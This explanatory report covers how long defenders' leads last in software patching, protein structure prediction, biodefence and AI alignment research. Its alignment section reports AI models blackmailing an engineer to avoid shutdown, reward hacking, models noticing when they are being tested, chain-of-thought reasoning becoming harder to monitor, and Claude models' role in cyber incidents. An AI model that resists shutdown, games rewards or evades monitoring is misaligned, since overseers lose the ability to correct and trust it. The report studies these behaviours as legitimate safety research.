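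Much of the open-source work was unfinished when the open-weight model arrived. On 2 November, days before Moonshot had promised to publish the weights, 4,458 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported (88%) had no known fix. If 10% of flaws had been repaired each month, 59% would have been open after five months. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic sent many of the reports in the last few weeks, and some of the flaws are minor or not real. About 28,400 more candidates were still waiting for either an outside review or a report to maintainers.

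### From a finished fix to a protected computer

A released fix may not work, and AI systems still wrote many faulty patches in DARPA's contest and in later tests. Mosk's data and Anthropic's dashboard show that a fix was released, but not whether it was correct. The large partners have staff and test systems to catch such errors, but a tired volunteer with 40 more reports to read is more likely to accept a faulty AI patch that looks plausible.

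Users then have to install the fix. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, reports that Microsoft's monthly update for November contained at least 1,000 fixes. Most home computers install these automatically, but a hospital or a bank has to test them first in case one breaks a system it depends on, so a larger update means more testing.

Many fixes must also wait for an equipment maker to include them in its own updates. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) describes a study of 23 network equipment makers by the security company Eclypsium. In five weeks of October and November, these companies issued 38 security notices about flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and 33 of them concerned third-party components, mostly open-source ones. Attackers have used two flaws in one such component to take over firewalls from Check Point and from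 Palo Alto Networks, which had been a Glasswing partner from the first day.

These delays can use up most of a seven-month lead. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the credit rating agency Moody's had found that organisations typically take three months to patch even flaws that attackers are exploiting. If a project takes the customary 90 days to fix a reported flaw, and its users take another three months to install the fix, one month is left to find the flaw, review it and write the report. Anthropic's reviewers have often needed more than a month for the review alone.

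Organisations can install updates faster, but hurried updates sometimes break things. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike, later a Glasswing partner, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Releasing the update in stages would have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike had not done so because it used this kind of update to respond quickly to new threats. A bad update that leaves a hospital without patient records for an afternoon can do as much harm as a minor attack, so hospitals have good reason to test updates before installing them, even while defenders' lead over attackers is running out.

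## Protein structure prediction and biological defence

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is among the most useful AI tools in science. Two of its creators at Google DeepMind won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A private company built AlphaFold, but it relied on data and tests that public funders had supported for decades. Spending on biological defence also has a long history. Much of it came after the anthrax letters of 2001, and some of it may have added to the danger.

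### Fifty years of shared data

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

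Since the 1970s, researchers have put the protein structures they solve in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish. The archive holds about 130,000 unique protein structures. Solving them again at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on solving structures in bulk. This work added to the varied collection that prediction programs need for training, though critics complained that few biologists needed many of the structures.

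The other preparation was a test. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has given teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. Nobody can adjust a prediction to fit a known answer. The main score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) ÷ 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction that places 70% within one ångström, 90% within two, 98% within four and all of them within eight scores 89.5. The organisers treat 90 as about as accurate as an experiment.

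Through 2016, the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, and many such pairs narrow down its shape. DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predictions in July 2021, and a year later it had published more than 200 million.

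DeepMind would have had almost nothing to train AlphaFold on without the Protein Data Bank, and few biologists would have believed the result so quickly if it had not been tested in the CASP prediction contest. DeepMind's own contribution to the timing was probably smaller. By July 2021 a University of Washington group that had heard an outline of the method had built a system nearly as accurate, so someone else might have developed one within a few years. No funder planned AlphaFold, so it was not targeted acceleration in the usual sense.

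### More basic research, no clear effect on drugs

Hill and Stein measured what biologists did with the predictions. Of the roughly 547,000 well-documented proteins they studied, about 8% already had an experimental structure before July 2021. AlphaFold added little for those proteins and a great deal for the rest, which makes the first group a useful comparison. Their model is roughly

log(expected papers) = group effect + year effect + β × (no earlier structure, after release)

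The count excludes papers that simply reported a new structure. By one estimate, research on the newly revealed proteins rose by 22% relative to research on the others (β = 0.201; e^0.201 ≈ 1.22). Across three ways of counting papers, the rise was 16 to 25%, and by 2024 it had reached 35 to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and papers on the newly revealed proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. The shift looks real, though some of it may be attention moving away from well-known proteins rather than extra research.

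Hill and Stein used the same method to study early drug research and found no detectable increase over three years in published tests of whether candidate drugs bind to the newly revealed proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such tests secret. A lack of possible targets is probably not the reason, since an NIH programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Before a company spends money on blocking a protein, it also needs to know what the protein does in a disease, which its predicted shape does not show.

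Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report larger benefits. In their study of 5 million papers, patents and other records, researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than other structural biologists. Yet Hill and Stein found that the total number of new experimental structures hardly changed. These results can both be true if the busiest laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, in which case much of the difference between researchers reflects who uses the tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this. They also found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers who built on it showed no rise in clinical citations. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind.

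Experimenters have kept working partly because AlphaFold still makes mistakes. In one comparison that Hill and Stein cite, about 10% of the amino acids it placed "very confidently" were clearly in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a drug attached. Many experimenters now start from a prediction when they interpret their X-ray data, especially for proteins unlike any in the archive.

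### Rentosertib and the length of clinical trials

A drug that AI helps to find still has to go through trials. Insilico Medicine used its own AI systems, not AlphaFold, to choose a target for a lung-scarring disease and design a drug for it, rentosertib. The company went from target to candidate drug in only about 18 months. Tests in people began around the end of 2021. In a 71-patient trial, published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little.

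Insilico gave rentosertib to the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would be about eight or nine years after the first human test. Even if AI had cut the 18-month search to a day, patients would get the drug only a year and a half sooner. Faster design could help more by producing candidates that fail less often, but one drug isn't enough to tell whether it does.

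### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed ahead

AlphaFold 2 was open almost from the start, so it gave nobody much of a lead. DeepMind restricted access to its successor, AlphaFold 3, which it announced with its sister company Isomorphic Labs in May 2024. The new model also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drugs. Fortune (2024) reported that researchers could at first use it only through a website, which was free for non-commercial projects. Isomorphic, meanwhile, used it to look for drugs. DeepMind said this arrangement balanced scientific access against commercial interests, according to a Nature report reprinted by Human Progress. Nature's editor-in-chief appeared to give biosecurity as a reason too, according to an essay from ASBMB, a society of biochemists.

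The restrictions gave other groups a reason to build their own version. MIT News describes a "global race" to produce one that companies could use.

| Model | Date | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | About equal overall, worse on antibodies |
| Protenix-v1 | February 2026 | 21 | Better, by its developers' tests |
| ESMFold2 | May 2026 | 24 | Much better on antibodies |

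In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2024), Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues report that they built their model from DeepMind's published description of AlphaFold 3 and trained it on structures from the same public archive, with about a quarter of the computing DeepMind used. On 541 recent structures, most differences between the two models' results were too small to separate from chance. A separate academic test, *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, found that AlphaFold 3 was still generally better at predicting how antibodies and certain immune-cell proteins bind to their targets.

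That advantage lasted until 2026. Protenix's developers say its first full version was the first fully open model to beat AlphaFold 3 with training data from the same period and similar model size and computing per prediction. By May, the open models were well ahead on antibodies. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gives success rates of 71% for ESMFold2 and 48% for AlphaFold 3 on one set of antibody structures, although the company took the AlphaFold figure from earlier published results and has an interest in promoting open models. Isomorphic had also unveiled a private model with substantial gains of its own earlier that year, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

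AlphaFold 3's lead lasted about six months for most purposes and nearly two years for antibodies. The six months is close to the seven that open-weight models needed to catch up in hacking. For proteins alone, AlphaFold 3's advantage was slight from the beginning. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that in the 2024 CASP contest it was only slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting how proteins fit together, and that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 made a very large number of attempts. Withholding a model does little to delay others when its method and training data are public.

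### What the United States bought after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence then rose from under $1 billion to more than $7 billion by 2005.

Part of the money went to Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004 with $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on medicines and vaccines that had no other large buyer. It was mostly pull funding, like the guarantee for pneumococcal vaccines. Its first big contract was to pay VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had technical problems, missed a deadline to start a trial, and lost the contract in 2006 without delivering a dose. Its vaccine was much further from completion than the pneumococcal ones had been, and the company had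 no other income to support it during a delay. Congress responded by creating BARDA, an agency that also pays for development in advance.

BioShield filled part of the national stockpile. It bought an older anthrax vaccine, antitoxins for anthrax and botulism, drugs for radiation exposure, a smallpox antiviral and a safer smallpox vaccine. Most of these products had no ordinary market, so many would probably not exist in useful quantities without public money. But the United States has had no comparable biological attack since, so nobody knows how well the stockpile would work in one, or whether it has deterred one.

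The closest thing to a test came in 2022, when mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread around the world. The safer smallpox vaccine also protected against mpox, an unplanned benefit of the programme. Although the vaccine had existed for years, people at risk had to queue for it. About 20 million doses had expired without being replaced in usable form, and the stockpile reportedly had only 2,400 ready when the outbreak reached the United States. More doses were in Denmark, some of them waiting for American inspectors to approve the factory.

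Experts also disagree about deterrence. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases its strategy for the United States on the idea that strong defences discourage attacks. An essay in the newsletter The Course Correct doubts that they will deter much. For example, a state might hesitate to use a contagious weapon because the disease could spread back to its own people. If the target country's defences also stop the disease from leaving the country, the weapon becomes safer for the attacker to use. This objection applies to conflicts between states, and the essay accepts that defence against a lone terrorist is more straightforward. Sharing vaccines widely would also protect people both inside and outside the target country.

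### More laboratories, and a suspect inside one

Developing defences against dangerous organisms means growing and studying them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of registered American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010. By about 2008, some 15,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous organisms and toxins. Nobody knows exactly how much that number had grown, because before 2001 the government did not keep a full count of who held these organisms and toxins.

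The FBI's investigation made this growth look more worrying. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for years, and investigators suggested that he wanted to rescue a troubled vaccine programme by showing that the country needed it. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

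There are serious doubts about Ivins's guilt. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2011 a National Research Council panel judged that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from a flask in Ivins's care but could not prove that they did, and in 2014 the GAO criticised the FBI's statistical methods. Some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he did it. But the panel agreed that the letters contained a strain used in laboratory research, so the spores very probably came from a laboratory even if Ivins did not send them.

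If the FBI was right, the attacker got his material and skills from biodefence research before the spending boom began. The boom then put many more people in a similar position. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each person with access had a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 1.5% with 1,500 people and about 14% with 15,000. The government tightened background checks and security after 2001, which should have lowered the risk per person, but that risk would have to fall by 90% to offset a tenfold increase in people.

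Accidents are easier to document. In 2015 the Pentagon found that staff at an army site in Utah had for years been sending out anthrax samples that they believed were dead but that contained live spores. The samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories, though nobody is known to have fallen ill.

### Screening DNA orders

Some newer defences, such as screening DNA orders, do not require anyone to handle a pathogen. Many companies that make DNA to order for research check each order against a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If software flags an order, an employee examines it and asks who the customer is. Screening makes it harder to turn a harmful design, including one made with AI, into a real organism.

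*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

AI can also weaken the screening. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners found that screening software missed many dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They told the software's makers privately, and together they wrote and distributed updates before publishing. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that looked most likely to work. This is good evidence that defenders can use a short lead, and it cost very little compared with a vaccine stockpile. But the researchers worked only on computers and didn't make the proteins to see which ones were dangerous, and the next generation of design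 tools may require further updates.

Better screening software helps only if companies use it well. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for parts of a dangerous virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. A malicious customer needs only one careless supplier, so protection can be weak even when the average detection rate is high. Screening in the United States has long been largely voluntary, and a company that does it carefully pays staff to review false alarms while less careful competitors save the money. Charities have funded free screening software, which lowers the cost, but software can't make a supplier investigate the orders it flags. There is no public count of how many harmful orders screening has stopped.

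### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Another way to give defenders an advantage is to train a biological model without the most dangerous data. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 as an open-weight model in February 2025. Its developers trained it on DNA from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

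In the developers' own tests, the exclusion left Evo 2 about as bad as guessing at predicting how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, though it did well on many other organisms. Evo 2 can still model viruses that infect only bacteria, and researchers have since used Evo models to design working ones, which may eventually help to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

The effect is not permanent, because anyone can train an open-weight model further. Researchers who did this with viral data in 2025 recovered part of the missing ability, although the retrained model was only modestly better than guessing at one practical prediction task. Leaving out the data therefore raises the cost and skill needed for misuse, but nobody has measured well by how much. It also makes the model less useful to vaccine designers.

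DeepMind had earlier taken a similar precaution by leaving viral proteins out of AlphaFold's public database for safety reasons, according to Hill and Stein. But it had published the code, so other scientists could predict the missing structures themselves, and by 2025 a group in Glasgow had put tens of thousands of them online for vaccine and drug research. The omission probably delayed both defenders and attackers only briefly.

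### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI has applied the idea of early access in biology. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers approved developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, for defensive projects such as detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders. The first partners include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building software to judge what an ordered DNA sequence would do, rather than only looking for matches to known sequences. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is testing whether the model helps it choose candidate medicines.

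The announcement gives no measured results, and the partners mostly describe what they intend to try. A useful test would give one screening team GPT-Rosalind and a similar team the best public model, then compare how many dangerous sequences each team's software catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

The defenders' advantage also depends on who else can get the model. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). In October it announced sponsored access for academic laboratories. Wider access probably does more for medicine than a small biodefence programme could, but every new group of users makes vetting harder.

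Another partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), wants the world to be able to make a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Designing the vaccine already takes only a small part of that time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later, after trials in tens of thousands of people. To come close to 100 days, CEPI will also need factories and trial sites ready before an outbreak begins.

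## Funding for AI alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Charities, governments and AI companies fund it in the hope that safety will advance faster than capability. The field's most widely used result, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), improved the behavior of language models and also made them much easier to sell.

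### How human feedback works

Many goals are hard to write down as a formula. A programmer can reward a program for scoring points in a game, but defining a good backflip for a simulated robot is much harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind avoided this problem by asking people which of two attempts looked better. They wanted human oversight of AI to take little enough effort to be practical. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the procedure, which runs in a loop.

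1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that agrees with the person's choices.
3. The system practises by trial and error, and the training program strengthens whatever earns a high score.
4. The program picks new pairs of clips, favouring those on which several versions of the reward model disagree most, and asks again.

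The reward model gives each clip a total score. *B-Pref* (2021) sets out how two such scores, *A* and *B*, become a prediction:

chance that the person prefers clip A = e^*A* ÷ (e^*A* + e^*B*)

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. A two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions better match people's choices, as measured by log loss. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new movements.

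OpenAI later applied the method to language models, having people compare written answers instead of clips. GPT-3 had learned only to continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was about 100 times larger. For a model of GPT-3's size, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months later. Google and Microsoft then hurried to release their own chatbots.

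### Did it speed up the race?

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post written after ChatGPT's success. He argued that human feedback mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers people have written, worked nearly as well. One commenter found this baffling, calling human feedback "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting Google and Microsoft against each other.

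The $10 billion figure is a guess with no calculation behind it. ChatGPT also used a newer underlying model than GPT-3, and unlike GPT-3 it was free and open to anyone through a simple web page. But the commenter is right that a raw language model would have made a poor consumer product.

Another commenter on the same post doubted that the safety researchers' work changed the timing much, because John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have used human feedback or something equally good anyway. This seems plausible to me, since companies had a strong incentive to make their models follow instructions.

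But the same argument also reduces the credit due to the funders. If somebody else would soon have built it, funding it early added only a little safety as well as a little speed.

There is also a case that holding the method back would have been worse. Companies would have kept building larger models without learning how to control them, and the public would have discovered later and more suddenly what those models could do. Researchers also needed working examples of human feedback to study how it fails, for instance when people reward an answer that only sounds convincing.

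Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) probably started the chatbot race months earlier, not years, because companies had other methods that worked nearly as well. It did not put safety ahead of capability, because the same training made models both more obedient and more useful. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, warns against treating progress in it as progress in alignment.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

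If safety and usefulness can improve together, a company can present an ordinary gain in usefulness as a safety advance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave this practice its name and tested how many safety benchmarks allow it.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weighted sum of the test results that best captures this shared pattern. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test results.

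They then compared the models' rankings on capability and on each safety benchmark. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the team treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

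| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 79% |
| Calibration error | Matching stated confidence to accuracy | 20% |
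| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability, and small design choices could decide whether a benchmark did. Suppose one model is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, so both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, another common measure, also rewards being right, so the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24 (lower is better). The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was about 96%.

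A test with a high correlation can still be useful. For example, a researcher who trains one model in two ways can use TruthfulQA to see which way works better. Ren and colleagues reply that people ignore such rules about how to use a test. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported scores on part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison.

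The correlation matters to funders mainly because a safety score that rises with capability will probably improve in next year's models without any grant. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant partly for research on overseeing AI, had a 78% correlation with capability, and general progress has since nearly solved it. In the results, the problems of sycophancy and weapons knowledge got worse as models improved, so targeted funding has a better chance of making a difference there.

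The strongest models in the study date from early 2024, so the correlations may look different now. Ren and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm". They measured popular benchmarks, which provide little evidence about whether theorists are right to worry about systems that don't exist yet.

### Two prize contests in 2022

Two contests in 2022 offered prizes for progress on problems that greater AI capability alone would not solve. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, ran one on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what its own calculations indicate.

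The organisers described an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so people watching the screen see nothing wrong, though the system's internal calculations may reflect the theft. If people train the system to answer questions, using cases they can check, it may learn to report either what happened or what a person watching the screen would believe. Both kinds of answer get the same score in training because they differ only when the people are fooled.

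The contest drew 197 proposals. The Center paid $274,000 for promising ideas, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. None of these ideas solved the problem. For each one, the organisers could describe a situation in which it might fail. The problem has been of more lasting use than the proposals, and researchers still use it to explain what a reliable lie detector for AI would have to do.

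The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, the model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. The organisers offered $250,000, including a first prize of $100,000. They received nearly 100 entries but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, a total of $55,000. An advantage of pull funding with strict judges is that the funder keeps the money that isn't awarded.

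Most of the winning results didn't hold for larger models. Google researchers tried the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing. As the models got larger, performance kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then rose again on six, and rose on one. Showing the models a worked example improved performance further. The contest had found real weaknesses in the models of 2022, but general progress removed many of them before anyone needed to fund a fix. Both contests, like the prizes for farm machinery, attracted entrants more reliably than they produced solutions.

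### Alignment training that carries over

The main test for alignment training is whether it works in situations the trainers did not foresee. In 2025 Anthropic put its Claude models into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model read that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it also found emails about his affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mostly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had used human feedback on ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent, sending emails and using other tools. They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The amounts are in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than a word.

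| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

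The last row is the most encouraging because its examples look least like the test. A user, rather than the AI, is tempted to break a rule, and the AI only gives advice. These examples worked as well as a set of text about the test situation that was 28 times larger. The quality of the examples also mattered a great deal. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

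In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models given identical alignment training adopted different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Li and Wichers did this work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, a form of push funding.

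Training directly on the test improved behavior less than the test results indicated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. A developer who trained only on the test would leave most of the problem in place and lose a way of detecting it.

Kutasov and colleagues used their own company's tests and models, mostly smaller ones. They do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. Such tests can also miss serious problems. After Claude models took part in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted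 solution.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is more consistent with the May results than it first appears, because those results showed only that the obvious kind of training generalizes poorly and that a better kind generalizes to some further tests. They did not show that the better kind generalizes to everything a much more capable model may be asked to do.

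### Reading a model's internal activity

If training can't guarantee good behaviour, developers need to notice bad behaviour. Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, but now prioritises work that could help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

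One practical method translates a language model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of numbers representing this activity into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Leaving out something important makes the rebuilt numbers less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions.

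Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not said so. That matters because a model might behave well only during tests. The method is a partial, practical answer to the problem behind the 2022 contest, but the training does not guarantee that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked their findings in other ways.

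Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools for deployed models, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Companies also sell this kind of monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and that simple detectors can pick up in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but its business suggests that customers will pay for some safety work.

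Developers have relied on an easier way of monitoring models, reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, but this method is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. The new monitors therefore partly replace a safeguard that weakens as models become more capable.

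Anthropic has acknowledged that safety is struggling to keep pace. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could catch up.

### Alignment research by AI

General progress in AI also speeds up alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found fixes for ten alignment failures, including deception, without making the models less capable. The fixes also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models more than four times larger.

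On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. If the original model scored 60 out of 100, Claude would have raised the score to 94 and the researchers' ideas would have raised it to 68. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because it could test and revise its ideas many times against a clear score. Many alignment problems, such as the diamond in the vault, have no such score.

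Checking for lost capability is a sensible response to safetywashing, since it shows that a fix did more than make the model generally better. But a system that can run alignment experiments can probably run capability experiments too, so funding automated alignment research helps safety pull ahead only if more of the extra work goes to safety than to capability.

### Safety's share of research

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 30,000, concerned safety. The annual number of safety papers about quadrupled over the period.

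The estimate uses a broad definition of safety based on subject, so it can include a paper on making image recognition more reliable as well as one on AI systems that deceive their owners. Ren and colleagues prefer to count only research whose goals can be separated from general capability, which would give a smaller share. Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort, because AI companies do much of the most expensive work and don't publish all of it.

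Spending is even harder to divide between safety and product development. An hour of human feedback may teach a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, write better emails, or both, and a company can record the cost under either category. In 2023 OpenAI promised to give, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

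## Why some leads lasted and others did not

The attempts so far range from a vaccine fund to a restricted AI model, so any comparison between them is rough. In the table, "strong" evidence means a comparison whose result other causes can't easily explain. "Moderate" means a comparison with serious flaws, and "weak" means hardly any comparison.

| Intervention | Did the target speed up? | Did it gain a lead? | How long did the lead last? | Did it also help the risk? | Evidence |
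|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine guarantee | Rollout probably, invention no | No human rival | Protection continues while Gavi pays | No sign | Moderate |
| German solar tariff | Yes | Yes, as solar became cheap | Still growing | No sign | Moderate |
| DARPA vehicle races | Robotaxis, perhaps by 1–5 years; army convoys hardly | No | – | Slightly, through weapons technology | Weak |
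| Deepfake detection | Research probably | Yes, over early face-swaps | 4–5 years at most | Probably little | Weak |
| Let's Encrypt | Yes, mainly on small sites | No, eavesdroppers came first | Protection has lasted about ten years | Yes, phishing sites use it too | Moderate |
| OSS-Fuzz | Probably, for small projects | Yes, on each flaw found | Up to 90 days | Possibly, as attackers can run the same fuzzers | Weak |
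| Rust in Android | Yes | Yes, fewer new flaws to attack | Still growing | No sign | Strong |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Yes, by months | Yes, on flaws reported privately | Usually up to 90 days | Possibly, through open tools | Moderate |
| Project Glasswing | Yes, at large companies | Yes | About 7 months over users of open-weight models | No rise in attacks so far | Moderate |
| AlphaFold | Basic research yes, drugs not detectably | Only AlphaFold 3, over other developers | 6 months for most purposes | Unknown | Moderate |
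| US biodefence after 2001 | Stockpile yes | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, as more people handle pathogens | Weak |
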